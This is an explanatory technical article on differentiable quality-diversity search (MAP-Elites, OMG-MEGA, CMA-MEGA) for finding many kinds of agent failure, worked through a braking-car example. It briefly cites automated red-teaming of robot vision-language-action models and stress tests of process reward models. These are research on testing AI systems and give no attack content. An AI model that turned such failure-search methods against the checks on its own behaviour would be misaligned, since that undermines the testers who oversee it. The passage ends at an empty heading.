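# Differentiable quality-diversity search for agent failures: using gradients of the objective and the measures

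## Searching for many kinds of failure, and what a gradient adds

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a collection of good solutions, whereas ordinary optimisation returns one. The user chooses a few features along which the solutions should differ, and the method searches for the best solution at each combination of feature values. Researchers in evolutionary computation developed these methods and used them to design robots, among other things. Testers of autonomous agents later adopted them, treating scenarios as solutions and counting a scenario as good if the agent does badly in it.

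Most of these methods use only the score and features that a test returns for each scenario. Differentiable quality diversity (DQD) is the special case in which the search can also use gradients, which describe how the score and features respond to a small change in the scenario. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) introduced this version of the problem and its best-known algorithm, CMA-MEGA.

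### Why the worst failure is not enough

An optimiser that searches for failures returns the worst one it can find, which is often of little use. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that guesses from a person's joystick movements which bottle the person wants, and then helps to reach it. The worst scenario is a person who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. They wanted to know how noisy the input can get before the robot fails, and how far apart two bottles must be for the robot to tell which one the person wants. Answering these questions requires finding failures across many noise levels and distances.

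The quality-diversity search unexpectedly found that when one bottle stood closely behind the other, the robot stopped at the front one and stayed there, even though the simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the back one. This happened because the robot's cost function included a term that dropped near any bottle, which made the robot overconfident about whichever one it reached first. Removing that term fixed the problem. With 10,000 simulated scenarios per run, quality-diversity search covered 62.8% of the combinations of bottle distance and user rationality, compared with 24.8% for an optimiser that looked only for the longest delays and 22.3% for random sampling.

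Finding varied failures can also help when retraining an agent. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, looked for failures in three neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each scenario had 25 adjustable numbers, such as object positions, camera pose and lighting. Searching only for a high failure rate tended to produce scenarios clustered around a few configurations. The team then retrained each network on its own occasional successes in the scenarios found, and measured success on the standard tasks and on held-out scenarios. One network, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 79.2% success after retraining on the varied scenarios and 64.8% after retraining on the clustered ones. Another, π0.5, averaged 80.9% and 79.1%, so the benefit depends a good deal on the network.

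*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a method for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, rewards scenarios for differing from one another, but different scenarios can trigger the same fault. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests the same type of agent, therefore checks separately that the failures it finds are distinct as behaviour. A search also varies failures only along the features that somebody thought to list, so it can fill its archive and still miss a whole class of failures. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers attacks on models that grade steps of reasoning, explicitly limits its coverage figure to the chosen space of attacks.

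### A braking car, and the vocabulary

A made-up example illustrates the terms. A car travels at speed v towards a stopped obstacle at distance g. Its driving system brakes after a reaction delay τ, slowing the car at 8 m/s². The car covers vτ metres before braking and v²/16 metres while braking.

The *scenario parameters*, written θ, are the n numbers that define one test. Here θ = (v, τ, g) and n = 3. The *objective* f is the score to maximise, which in failure search means how badly the agent does:

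f = vτ + v²/16 − g

This is the overshoot in metres. A positive value means a crash, and a negative value means the car stops with that much distance to spare. A *measure* m is a feature along which failures should differ, and a search can have k of them. The car example has one, the headway time m = g/v, which is the time in seconds the car would take to reach the obstacle at its present speed. At v = 20 m/s, τ = 1 s and g = 50 m, f is 20 + 25 − 50 = −5, so the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle, and m is 2.5 s.

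The worst case is clearly top speed, the longest delay and no gap, so finding it doesn't require a search. A tester would rather know how much headway is enough. In this toy example, rewriting the objective as f = v(τ + v/16 − m) shows that the car crashes whenever τ + v/16 exceeds the headway m. With a one-second delay and 2.5 seconds of headway, it crashes above 24 m/s. Real tests have no such formula, so the search has to map the boundary between crashing and not crashing by trial.

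The map is called the *archive*. It divides the range of the measures into regions called *cells*. For example, headways from 0 to 4 seconds could be divided into eight half-second cells. Each cell keeps only the scenario with the worst crash, or the nearest miss, found at that headway. This scenario is the cell's *elite*. *Coverage* is the share of cells that have an elite. The *QD-score* is the sum of all elites' objective values, often divided by the number of cells. Empty cells count as zero, so the score is misleading if f can be negative, because filling an empty cell with a value of −5 would lower it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore rescale their objectives to run from 0 to 100.

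### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described a simple way to fill an archive, and many later methods build on it. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, starts with a batch of random scenarios and files each one in its cell. In the common version for continuous parameters, it then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an elite at random.
2. Add Gaussian noise to its parameters: θ′ = θ + σN(0, I), where σ sets the size of the noise and each parameter gets its own independent draw.
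3. Run the test on θ′ to obtain f and the measures.
4. Keep θ′ if its cell is empty or if it beats the elite there. Otherwise throw it away.

Suppose the archive holds only the scenario above, in the cell for 2.5 to 3 seconds. Adding noise to it gives v = 22, τ = 0.9, g = 48. The new headway of 2.18 seconds falls in an empty cell, and the overshoot is 2.05 metres, so this is the search's first crash. A second draw gives v = 21, τ = 1.1, g = 53. Its headway of 2.52 seconds falls in the original cell, and it replaces the scenario there because its overshoot of −2.34 metres is higher than −5. The archive now fills two of its eight cells.

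Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons for an empty cell at the end of a run. Either no scenario with that cell's features exists, or one exists and the search missed it. The second reason matters most to a tester, because it means an empty cell is not evidence of safety.

The loop also needs many simulated runs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs numerous evaluations, and in agent testing each evaluation takes at least one run. Picking elites more cleverly might not reduce that number, judging by results from a related algorithm that keeps a population without cells. On a simulated walking robot, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, found that a moderate preference for high-scoring parents did no better than picking at random, and a strong preference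 cut the QD-score by 44% or more. The other option is to change the noise in step 2.

### Better steps: CMA-ES and gradients

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), described in Hansen's *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), learns what noise to add. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, with a mean, a covariance matrix and an overall step size. Each round it samples a batch, ranks the samples by score and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ones. It also reshapes the covariance to make steps like the successful ones more likely. The step size grows when recent moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. The method uses only the ranking of the scores and no derivatives, and Hansen recommends it for rugged landscapes with sharp bends, jumps and noise. On its own, CMA-ES searches for a single optimum. In 2020, Fontaine, Nikolaidis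 and two co-authors introduced a variant called CMA-ME that ranks samples by *improvement* (Δ), or how much each adds to the archive. The drawback is the size of the covariance matrix, which has about half a million distinct entries to learn at n = 1,000.

A gradient supplies a direction without that learning. It is the list of a function's slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. For the car, f has slope τ + v/8 in speed, v in delay and −1 in gap, so the gradient at the starting scenario is (3.5, 20, −1). A tenth of a second more delay adds two metres of overshoot. One more metre per second of speed adds about 3.5 metres; the exact figure is 3.56, because the slope increases with speed. The gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed.

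Automatic differentiation computes the slopes, so nobody has to derive them by hand. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that the method breaks a program into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines these by the chain rule. For the car, the program first runs forwards, computing vτ = 20, v²/16 = 25, and their sum minus g, which is −5. A reverse pass then works back from the result. The term vτ contributes a slope of τ = 1 for speed and v = 20 for delay, the term v²/16 contributes another 2.5 for speed, and the gap gets −1. The total for speed is therefore 3.5. One reverse pass yields every slope, however many parameters there are. Baydin and colleagues report that this typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function, and at most six times as much; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep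 Learning* (2026) gives a figure of about four to five times. Nudging each of n parameters in turn would take on the order of n runs. Each measure needs its own reverse pass, and the computer must store or recompute the intermediate values of the forward run, which can take a lot of memory in a long simulation.

### The differentiable problem, and why dimension matters

Fontaine and Nikolaidis start from the ordinary quality-diversity problem, which has an objective f: ℝⁿ → ℝ and k measures that together form a function m: ℝⁿ → ℝᵏ. For every point s that the measures can reach, the task is to find the θ with m(θ) = s and the largest possible f(θ). There are infinitely many such points, so in practice the search divides them into M cells and maximises the sum of f(θᵢ) over the elites θ₁ to θ_M. Differentiable quality diversity keeps the same goal and archive but requires f and every measure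 to have first derivatives. The braking car example meets this requirement as long as the car is moving.

Gradients hardly matter with three parameters, because random noise will soon find a useful change, but with hundreds of parameters it will not. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all n directions, and to a first approximation only the part of a step that lies along a function's gradient changes that function. That part is typically about 1/√n of the step's length: 58% for the car's three parameters, 20% for the 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues varied, and 3% for a thousand parameters. Larger noise does not solve this, because the part perpendicular to the gradient grows in proportion.

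Random starting points crowd together in a similar way. In one of the 2021 benchmarks, each of two measures is the sum of 500 parameters, and each parameter can contribute between −5.12 and 5.12. The edges of the archive lie at ±2,560, but when parameters are drawn uniformly from that range, their sum has a standard deviation of only about 66, so almost every random scenario lands near the centre. After 10,000 iterations, MAP-Elites had filled 1.17% of this archive and CMA-MEGA had filled all of it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose the benchmark because its edges are hard to reach, so the size of that gap does not predict the gap on an ordinary test. The crowding itself is fairly common, and it also appeared in the robot-arm study with two bottles, where a scenario had only nine parameters.

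The braking formula has gradients because it can be written down. In a real test, the score depends on an agent that perceives and acts over many steps, and the outcome may be only a pass or fail. Zhao and colleagues ran each scenario four times and counted the failures, which gives no useful gradient. They searched with CMA-ES, which doesn't need gradients. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, writes that scenario generation "is not a DQD problem" because the gradients are typically unavailable, though he adds that a search can use approximations. These might come from a neural network trained to predict the test's outcome, or from a simulator built so that derivatives can pass through it. This leaves the questions of where to get gradients when an agent is in the loop and whether they are worth having.

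## Branching along objective and measure gradients: OMG-MEGA

Suppose for now that a tester can compute the gradients of the objective f and of every measure m. A small step along ∇f makes the failure worse. A small step along ∇m raises the measure, but the tester wants scenarios at every value of the measure, and a search that kept stepping that way would produce them only at the high end. Fontaine and Nikolaidis instead step along random combinations of the gradients. The simpler of their two algorithms, OMG-MEGA, is MAP-Elites with this step in place of random noise.

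### The branching step

The derivation starts from a weighted sum of the objective and the measures:

g(θ) = |c₀| f(θ) + c₁m₁(θ) + … + cₖmₖ(θ)

The weights c₀ to cₖ are the *gradient coefficients*. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so g rises fastest along the same mixture of ∇f and the measure gradients. One step in that direction turns a scenario θ into a new one:

θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f(θ) + Σⱼ cⱼ∇mⱼ(θ)

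The search takes a single step instead of continuing to the maximum of g, then draws new coefficients, which define a different g and direction.

The signs and sizes of c₁ to cₖ decide where the scenario goes in measure space. With two measures, coefficients of 1 and 1 tend to raise both, while 1 and −1 tend to raise the first and lower the second. More exactly, a small step changes measure i by

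mᵢ(θ′) − mᵢ(θ) ≈ |c₀| ∇mᵢ·∇f + Σⱼ cⱼ ∇mᵢ·∇mⱼ

Each dot stands for a dot product, which multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of perpendicular gradients is zero, so if all the gradients are perpendicular, each coefficient changes only its own measure. Usually they aren't perpendicular, and changing one coefficient shifts several measures. The coefficients can still be chosen to move the scenario in any direction of measure space, unless one measure's gradient is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if a tester fixed the car's speed and used both gap and headway as measures, the two gradients would be parallel, and no step could change one measure without the other.

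Branching also avoids wasteful Gaussian sampling in high dimensions. Each step is a random combination of the objective and measure gradients, so with two measures and a thousand parameters, the search draws three coefficients instead of a thousand numbers. This reduction depends on having few measures. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) describes tasks with 240 parameters and 784 measures, where a combination would have more coefficients than parameters.

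OMG-MEGA uses |c₀| as the objective coefficient because the goal is to find both low and high values of each measure but only high values of the objective. Without the absolute value, half of all draws would include a step towards scenarios that the agent handles better. CMA-MEGA, which learns its coefficients during the search, uses c₀ without the absolute value, as the formula in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) shows.

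Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this search a *gradient arborescence*. In graph theory, an arborescence is a tree whose edges all point away from the root, and they chose the word to stress that the branching has a direction. Ordinary gradient ascent follows one path up the objective, while a gradient arborescence climbs the objective and also branches along the measures, so one scenario can have many descendants in different parts of the archive. OMG-MEGA stands for "objective and measure gradient MAP-Elites via a gradient arborescence".

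### The algorithm

Only the second step of the MAP-Elites loop changes. Where MAP-Elites would add noise to the elite θ it has picked, OMG-MEGA does the following:

1. Compute ∇f and every ∇mⱼ at θ, and divide each gradient by its length.
2. Draw the k+1 coefficients from a Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed spread, σg.
3. Form θ′ with the branching step.

In the 2021 experiments, the search started from 100 random scenarios and made 36 new ones per round, each with its own parent and coefficients. The spread of the coefficients, σg, works like a learning rate, because a larger spread tends to give larger coefficients and therefore longer steps.

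The branching step requires parameters that can change by small amounts, so it can't be applied directly to a discrete choice, such as rain or snow. *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces* (2023) adapts the idea to discrete choices by using the gradients to build a probability distribution over possible new solutions and sampling from it.

### Two branches of the braking car

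The braking example started at θ = (20, 1, 50), with f = −5 and a headway of 2.5 seconds. For speed, delay and gap in that order, the two gradients are

∇f = (3.5, 20, −1), with length 20.3

∇m = (−g/v², 0, 1/v) = (−0.125, 0, 0.05), with length 0.135

Dividing each by its length gives (0.172, 0.984, −0.049) and (−0.928, 0, 0.371).

Suppose the first draw is c = (0.5, −2), which steps toward a worse outcome and a shorter headway. Half the first vector minus twice the second gives a step of (1.94, 0.49, −0.77). The new car travels at 21.9 m/s with a delay of 1.49 seconds and a gap of 49.2 metres. It overshoots by about 13.6 metres at a headway of 2.24 seconds.

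A second draw from the same parent, c = (0.5, 2), favours a longer headway. Its step is (−1.77, 0.49, 0.72), and in the resulting scenario the car stops about 2.75 metres short at a headway of 2.78 seconds. If the archive held only the original scenario, the first branch would add a crash in a new cell, and the second would replace the original in its cell.

Both branches have the same objective coefficient, but f rises by 18.6 metres in one and only 2.2 in the other. The rises differ because driving faster or closer shortens the headway and also worsens the crash, so the objective and measure gradients overlap. Based on the slopes at the start, the objective gradient adds about 10.2 metres to f in each branch, while the measure gradient adds another 7.2 metres in the first and subtracts 7.2 in the second. The remaining difference arises because the slopes change along the way.

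A positive objective coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee a worse failure. With c = (0.5, 4), the headway grows to 3.14 seconds and f falls to −10.3. The search would still keep this scenario if the cell for 3 to 3.5 seconds were empty.

In any domain, the direction of a gradient step depends on the units of the parameters. Delay makes up nearly all of the normalised ∇f in this example only because it is measured in seconds. In milliseconds, its slope would be 0.02 instead of 20, and the normalised gradient would be (0.96, 0.005, −0.27). The step would then barely change the delay and would mostly raise the speed. Normalising doesn't fix this, because dividing a gradient by its length leaves its direction unchanged.

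The remedy is to rescale the parameters before the search starts, for example by dividing each one by its plausible range. If speeds run up to 40 m/s, delays up to 2 seconds and gaps up to 100 metres, the slopes per full range are 140, 40 and −100. Speed then has the largest effect, followed by the gap. MAP-Elites also needs rescaled parameters, because it adds noise of the same size to every parameter.

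### Why the gradients need normalising

In the car example, ∇f is about 150 times as long as ∇m. Without normalisation, the draws (0.5, −2) and (0.5, 2) would both raise the delay from one second to eleven. The new headways, 2.25 and 2.31 seconds, would fall in the same cell even though the coefficients on ∇m have opposite signs. Smaller coefficients would give a sensible delay, but the headway would barely change.

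Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured the effect on three benchmark tasks with 1,000 parameters each. Two of them, sphere and Rastrigin, use the measures described earlier, which each add up 500 parameters. The objective is a smooth bowl in sphere and a rippled bowl in Rastrigin. In the third task, the parameters are the joint angles of a robot arm, the measures give the position of its hand, and the objective rewards similar angles. Because raw gradients have different lengths, each version had its own σg. For the arm with raw gradients, they tried seven values between 0.0001 and 100 and kept the best.

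| Task | QD-score, normalised | QD-score, raw | Coverage, normalised | Coverage, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 71.6 | 57.0 | 92.1% | 67.3% |
| Rastrigin | 55.9 | 16.6 | 77.0% | 26.0% |
| Arm | 44.1 | 0.85 | 44.1% | 7.0% |

The arm result collapsed because the objective and measure gradients differ so much in size. The objective gradient had an average length of about 10⁻², and the measure gradients about 10². Turning a joint near the shoulder swings most of the arm, whereas changing one angle among a thousand has little effect on how similar the angles are. The best σg for raw gradients was 10⁻⁴, so the measure part of a typical step was about 10⁻² long and the objective part about 10⁻⁶. The search moved the hand but did almost nothing to even out the angles. Its best arm scored 12.6 out of 100, while the normalised version reached 100.

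A larger σg would not have helped. Raising σg to 1 would increase the objective part to 10⁻², but the measure part would then turn each joint by about three radians, nearly half a circle. The gradients at the starting position do not reliably predict the effect of a move that large.

On the sphere task, both versions found the best possible solution. But the objective gets steeper with distance from the optimum, so far away the raw objective gradient outweighed the measure gradients. The search easily filled the cells near the optimum but struggled with cells where even the best solution scores lower. In failure search, those cells would be the regions where the agent fails only mildly, which a tester needs to see where failure begins.

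Normalising a gradient discards its length, which carries useful information. In ordinary gradient ascent, steps shrink as the slope flattens near a peak, but a normalised gradient has length one however gentle the slope. If the slope is exactly zero, the division is undefined, and software has to handle that case. *Optimizing with CMA-MEGA in Jax*, an example from the quality-diversity library QDax, replaces the undefined values with zeros.

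Fontaine and Nikolaidis argue that the trade is worth making in quality diversity, where the scenarios between the extremes matter as much as the extremes. The search should therefore set its step length independently of the gradient's magnitude. They tested this only on OMG-MEGA. They expected CMA-MEGA to benefit too, since changing gradient lengths could interfere with the coefficients it learns, but they left that experiment for later.

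### Following only the objective gradient

A tester might have a gradient for the failure score but none for the measures. To find out how much the missing gradients matter, Fontaine and Nikolaidis built OG-MAP-Elites, which uses only the objective gradient. It makes two scenarios from each elite it picks. It creates the first, θ′, by adding ordinary MAP-Elites noise to the elite, and the second by taking a step from θ′ along the objective gradient, θ″ = θ′ + η∇f(θ′), where η is a fixed step size. Both then compete for a place in the archive as usual. The OG-MAP-Elites (line) variant supplements the noise with a random move along the line between two elites. GA-ME, a baseline in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025), is much like the line variant.

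These methods cannot aim at a different part of the archive. In the car example, a step of 0.05∇f from the original scenario adds a second of delay and turns the 5-metre margin into an overshoot of 15.8 metres, but it changes the headway by only 0.02 seconds. Any larger move across the archive has to come from the noise, which has the same trouble with high dimensions as MAP-Elites.

On the sphere task, OG-MAP-Elites found the best possible solution but filled only 1.7% of the archive, compared with 92% for OMG-MEGA. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis saw a similar gap in a five-measure task that arranges coloured circles to match a picture, where GA-ME covered 0.19% of the archive and CMA-MEGA covered 4.54%. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of measure gradients alone, because CMA-MEGA also adapts its coefficients.

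On the arm task, however, OG-MAP-Elites covered 58% of the archive and OMG-MEGA only 44%. Good arm positions lie close together in parameter space, so climbing the objective finds that region and noise then fills the cells around it. OMG-MEGA reached the outer edge of the archive but left gaps next to the cells it had filled. Making noise and gradient steps separate moves in OG-MAP-Elites allowed several uphill steps in a row. This raised its coverage to 66% on the arm task but slightly lowered its already very low coverage on the sphere task.

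Experiments with simulated robots suggest the same thing. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared versions of CMA-MEGA with PGA-MAP-Elites, the reinforcement-learning method that inspired OG-MAP-Elites. The closest version of CMA-MEGA did not differ significantly from PGA-MAP-Elites in QD-score in any environment. The paper attributes the contrast with the 2021 benchmarks to their measure space, which is so hard to explore that OG-MAP-Elites stays stuck in the centre. The comparison was uneven, because PGA-MAP-Elites also took five million objective-gradient steps, while the CMA-MEGA versions computed about 5,000 objective gradients. Still, measure gradients seem to matter most when noise alone can't spread solutions across the archive, and a tester can easily check whether it can by running MAP-Elites first.

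### Overshooting the edges

OMG-MEGA draws its coefficients from the same Gaussian throughout the search, wherever the parent scenario lies, which causes problems at the edges of measure space. In the sphere and Rastrigin tasks, each measure has a slope of 1 in each of its 500 parameters, so its gradient has length √500, or about 22.4. A coefficient of 10 along the normalised gradient therefore shifts the measure by about 224, which is more than four cells. A step of that size works well in the middle of an archive 100 cells wide.

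The slope stays the same all the way to the edge, so the steps don't get shorter there. Suppose all 500 parameters are at 5.1, just inside the limit of 5.12, which puts the measure at 2,550. A coefficient of 10 raises each parameter to about 5.55. Beyond the limit, a parameter θᵢ contributes only 5.12/θᵢ to the measure, or about 0.92 here, so the measure drops to roughly 460, most of the way back to the centre. A positive coefficient avoids this only if it is below about 0.45, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 produces a value between 0 and 0.45 in about 2% of draws.

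The published setting for both tasks is σg = 10, but the notation doesn't make it entirely clear whether 10 is a standard deviation or a variance. The CMA-MEGA example in QDax treats it as a variance and uses its square root, 3.16, as the standard deviation. In that case, about 6% of draws would be small enough.

In an agent test, overshooting can also produce an impossible scenario. If the braking car starts one metre from the obstacle, the draw (0.5, −2) puts the obstacle a metre behind the car. The search must then discard the scenario or move it back within bounds, and in either case the draw adds little to the search.

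Overshooting slows OMG-MEGA, but it still reaches 92% coverage on the sphere task. A smaller σg would help at the edges of the archive but slow the search everywhere else. In the example with parameters at 5.1, the largest step that doesn't overshoot shifts the measure by 10, a fifth of a cell. In the middle of the archive, most steps of that size would end in the cell where they started.

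## Learning how to mix the gradients: CMA-MEGA

OMG-MEGA overshoots the edges of the archive because it always draws its gradient coefficients from the same Gaussian. CMA-MEGA, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis introduced alongside it, uses CMA-ES to adjust that Gaussian during the search. In each round, it also creates all the branches from one scenario, the *search point*, and then moves that point.

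*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* explains the intuition. If a tester knew how the search point's failure score and measures should change, some mixture of their gradients would give the parameter change that produces those changes. The search therefore only has to learn a good mixture, meaning one whose branches add a lot to the archive.

### One round of the search

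The search begins with an empty archive, a starting scenario θ₀ and a Gaussian N(μ, Σ) over coefficient vectors. At first the mean μ is zero and the covariance Σ is σg times the identity matrix, so positive and negative coefficients are equally likely. Each round then has seven steps:

1. Test the search point θ and file it in the archive if it earns a place. Compute the gradients of f and of the k measures at θ, and divide each by its length.
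2. Draw λ coefficient vectors from N(μ, Σ).
3. Use each vector to mix the gradients into a step ∇ᵢ, as in OMG-MEGA but without the absolute value on c₀. Add each step to θ to make a branch, then test the branch and file it.
4. Rank the branches by their improvement Δ.
5. Move the search point by a weighted average of the steps: θ ← θ + η Σᵢ wᵢ∇₍ᵢ₎. Here ∇₍ᵢ₎ is the step with rank i, the weights wᵢ fall with rank, and η is a learning rate.
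6. Update μ and Σ from the same ranking, using the normal CMA-ES rules.
7. If the archive did not change during the round, restart. Reset μ and Σ to their initial values and move θ to a randomly chosen elite.

In the 2021 experiments, λ was 36, so each round took 37 tests, including one on the search point. The weights come from CMA-ES. In Hansen's description, they sum to one, and a typical setting gives positive weight only to the better half of the samples, which here would be 18 branches.

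These rules deal with the overshooting described earlier. Suppose the search point has reached the edge of the sphere archive, where any coefficient above about 0.45 sends a branch back towards the centre. The cells near the centre already have elites, so these long steps rank below short ones, which stay near the edge and can still improve the archive. CMA-ES then narrows the Gaussian, and the next round's steps are shorter.

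### Ranking the braking car's branches

The braking example needs two adjustments. The first is to add 20 to f, which keeps the scores here from being negative. They should not be negative because a branch in an empty cell gets its whole score as its improvement. The second is to make the headway cells 0.2 seconds wide. The search point (20, 1, 50) now scores 15 and is in the cell for 2.4 to 2.6 seconds.

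The previous section covered two branches from this point. A third branch, with c = (1, 0), follows only the objective gradient. It raises the delay to 1.98 seconds and barely changes the speed or gap, and the car overshoots by 15.5 metres.

| Coefficients | Headway | Score | Cell | Improvement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −2) | 2.24 s | 33.6 | new | 33.6 | 1 |
| (0.5, 2) | 2.78 s | 17.25 | new | 17.25 | 2 |
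| (1, 0) | 2.48 s | 35.5 | occupied | 20.5 | 3 |

For an occupied cell, the improvement is the new score minus the elite's score, which for the last branch is 35.5 − 15 = 20.5. This branch ranks last even though 20.5 is more than 17.25, because branches that fill new cells come first, in order of score. The others follow, in order of improvement. The archive keeps the 35.5 scenario regardless, since rank affects only where the search goes next.

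CMA-MEGA took this ranking from CMA-ME. The 2019 preprint that introduced CMA-ME, *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, also proposed two alternatives. One optimises the objective alone, and the other rewards progress through measure space in a randomly chosen direction.

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the search point moves by

0.6 (1.94, 0.49, −0.77) + 0.3 (−1.77, 0.49, 0.72) + 0.1 (0.17, 0.98, −0.05) ≈ (0.65, 0.54, −0.25)

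The car now travels at 20.65 m/s with a delay of 1.54 seconds and a gap of 49.75 metres. Averaging the coefficients with the same weights gives (0.55, −0.6), and a branch with those coefficients would have landed at exactly this point. CMA-ES normally also moves its mean to these average coefficients, so the next round's draws will tend towards worse crashes and shorter headways.

The new search point scores 28.7 at a headway of 2.41 seconds. It is still in its old cell, where the elite scores 35.5, so the archive won't keep it, but a search point doesn't have to be an elite. The search point moved little in headway because the two top-ranked branches went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. In this round, ranking by plain improvement instead of putting new cells first would have placed the 35.5 scenario second and moved the search point farther, to 2.36 seconds, in the next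 cell.

Short moves of this kind can harm the search. In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) searched for varied ways for simulated robots to walk. Their solutions were neural-network controllers, and they used reinforcement learning to estimate the gradients. They argue that if the search point lands too near its old cell, many new branches fall in cells that the last round has just filled. The archive then improves little, and the search may leave a promising region too early.

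They replaced the single step with ten iterations of ordinary training on a combined reward, using the new mean coefficients as its weights. Repeating the original step ten times would not have been equivalent, because its gradients are only accurate near the point where the algorithm computed them. On a humanoid robot, the ten training iterations did much better than the single step. Cutting them to five made results vary a lot between runs and lowered coverage, but halving the training used to estimate the gradients did no harm.

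### What the ranking maximises

The two-stage ranking doesn't follow the QD-score, by which the 35.5 scenario is worth more than the 17.25 one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis worked out what it follows instead, which is the QD-score with a bonus for each filled cell:

J₂ = Σᵢ [f(θᵢ) + bᵢC]

Here bᵢ is 1 if cell i has an elite and 0 if it is empty. C is the size of the bonus, and it must be more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest possible values of f. If scores run from 0 to 100, a bonus of 201 is enough. The three branches of the braking car then add 234.6, 218.25 and 20.5 to J₂, which ranks them in the same order as the table.

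To prove that the orders always match, they take any two branches that change the archive and consider three cases:

- **One fills a new cell and the other improves an occupied one.** The first adds its score plus C. The second adds the difference between two scores, which is less than half of C. The new cell therefore wins, as it does in the two-stage ranking.
- **Both fill new cells.** Each gets the same bonus, so the one with the higher score wins.
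- **Both improve occupied cells.** Neither gets a bonus, so the one with the larger improvement wins.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of its samples, so it doesn't need a value for C. Giving it the two-stage ranking has the same effect as having it maximise J₂.

Akimoto and three co-authors showed in 2010 that CMA-ES approximately follows the *natural gradient* of whatever it maximises, up to a scale factor. An ordinary gradient treats a shift of 0.1 in the mean of a Gaussian as the same size of change however wide the Gaussian is. A natural gradient accounts for how much the distribution changes, so a shift of 0.1 is large for a standard deviation of 0.05 and negligible for one of 10. Combining the two results, Fontaine and Nikolaidis conclude that CMA-MEGA adjusts its coefficients along an approximate natural gradient of J₂. CMA-ME does the same with the scenario parameters.

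The result explains what a single update does, with the archive and search point held fixed. It doesn't guarantee that the search will fill the archive or find the worst failure in any cell. The result also shows that the search puts coverage first. As long as some branches still reach empty cells, those branches determine the direction of the search, even if the agent handles the new scenarios well. A tester who cares mainly about severe failures may not want this priority.

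Quality also suffers once a cell has a good elite. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* describes the ranking as ascent on f minus the score already achieved at the same place in the archive. After the third branch raises its cell to 35.5, a scenario that scores 36 there improves the archive by only 0.5. The search therefore tends to leave that cell, even if much worse crashes are possible in it. The next section describes the thresholds this paper proposes, which rise more slowly than the elites' scores.

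### A target that moves, and restarts

The archive and the search point both change between rounds. In the braking example, reaching the cells for 2.2–2.4 and 2.6–2.8 seconds earned a bonus in the first round but no longer does in the second. From the new search point, with an objective coefficient of 0.55, a branch needs a headway coefficient of about −1.7 to reach the next empty cell below or 2.8 to reach the next one above. The learned mean of −0.6 is still useful because it favours the nearer of these two cells. After a few more rounds in the same direction, it could favour cells that are already full.

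Fontaine and Nikolaidis assume that CMA-ES is robust enough to cope with these changes, and in their noise-free benchmarks it seems to have been. On Batra and colleagues' noisy walking robots, however, the step size quickly diverged and training became unstable. This surprised them because CMA-ES had as few as three coefficients to learn. They suspected the cause was its step-size control, which relies on a fairly stable, noise-free objective. Hansen also notes that this mechanism does not find near-optimal step sizes on very noisy functions.

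Training worked after the team switched to xNES, a related method that uses the same update rule as CMA-ES but without its running record of past moves. The robots' scores were noisy and the archive kept changing, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the step size explode. Even with xNES, the step size exploded again when the team estimated the gradients with TD3, a different reinforcement-learning method. Coverage still reached 100%, because controllers that behaved almost at random landed in distant cells by chance. A tester with a noisy simulator should therefore check the step size and the elites' scores before trusting a full archive.

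Restarts limit how long the search can follow an outdated mixture, but if they are too frequent, CMA-ES has no time to learn. On the sphere task with an archive of 100 × 100 cells, CMA-ME and MAP-Elites each covered about 1.2%. With 500 × 500 cells, CMA-ME covered 7.7% and MAP-Elites 2.9%. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute CMA-ME's poor result in the coarser archive to frequent restarts, which occur because a whole batch often lands in occupied cells without improving any of them. A CMA-ME search that restarts every round is little more than MAP-Elites with one parent per batch. By the same reasoning, a CMA-MEGA search that kept restarting would resemble OMG-MEGA with one parent per batch.

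*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* instead attributes CMA-ME's trouble with coarse archives to a target that changes faster than CMA-ES can adapt. A finer archive would help under either explanation, so the comparison can't show which is correct. The paper also notes that CMA-ME restarts repeatedly when the objective is flat. In failure search, this would happen if every crash received the same score, because a cell that already held a crash could never improve.

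In one experiment from the same paper, CMA-MEGA used a more relaxed restart rule. It restarted only under CMA-ES's own convergence rules, so a round without improvement was not enough to trigger a restart.

### The Adam variant

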